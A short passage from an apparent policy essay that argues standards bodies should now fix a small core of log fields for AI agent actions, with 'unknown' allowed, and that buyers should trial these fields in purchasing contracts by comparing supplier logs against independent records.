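These objections justify keeping the standard small, but not waiting for agents to stop changing. Some facts will matter however agents are designed: who acted, under what permission, when, what the agent sent, what came back, and what took effect. Standards bodies could settle those fields now, with "unknown" as an allowed value, and leave the format for reasoning and memory optional while researchers test it. They should publish the sample runs at the same time and set a date for revision.

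Governments and large companies could test the core fields in their purchasing contracts before any law requires them. Each contract should include a trial in which the buyer compares the supplier's log with an independent record. If two suppliers fill in the same fields and get different totals for the same refunds, the buyer will have found a fault in the definitions while it is still easy to fix.
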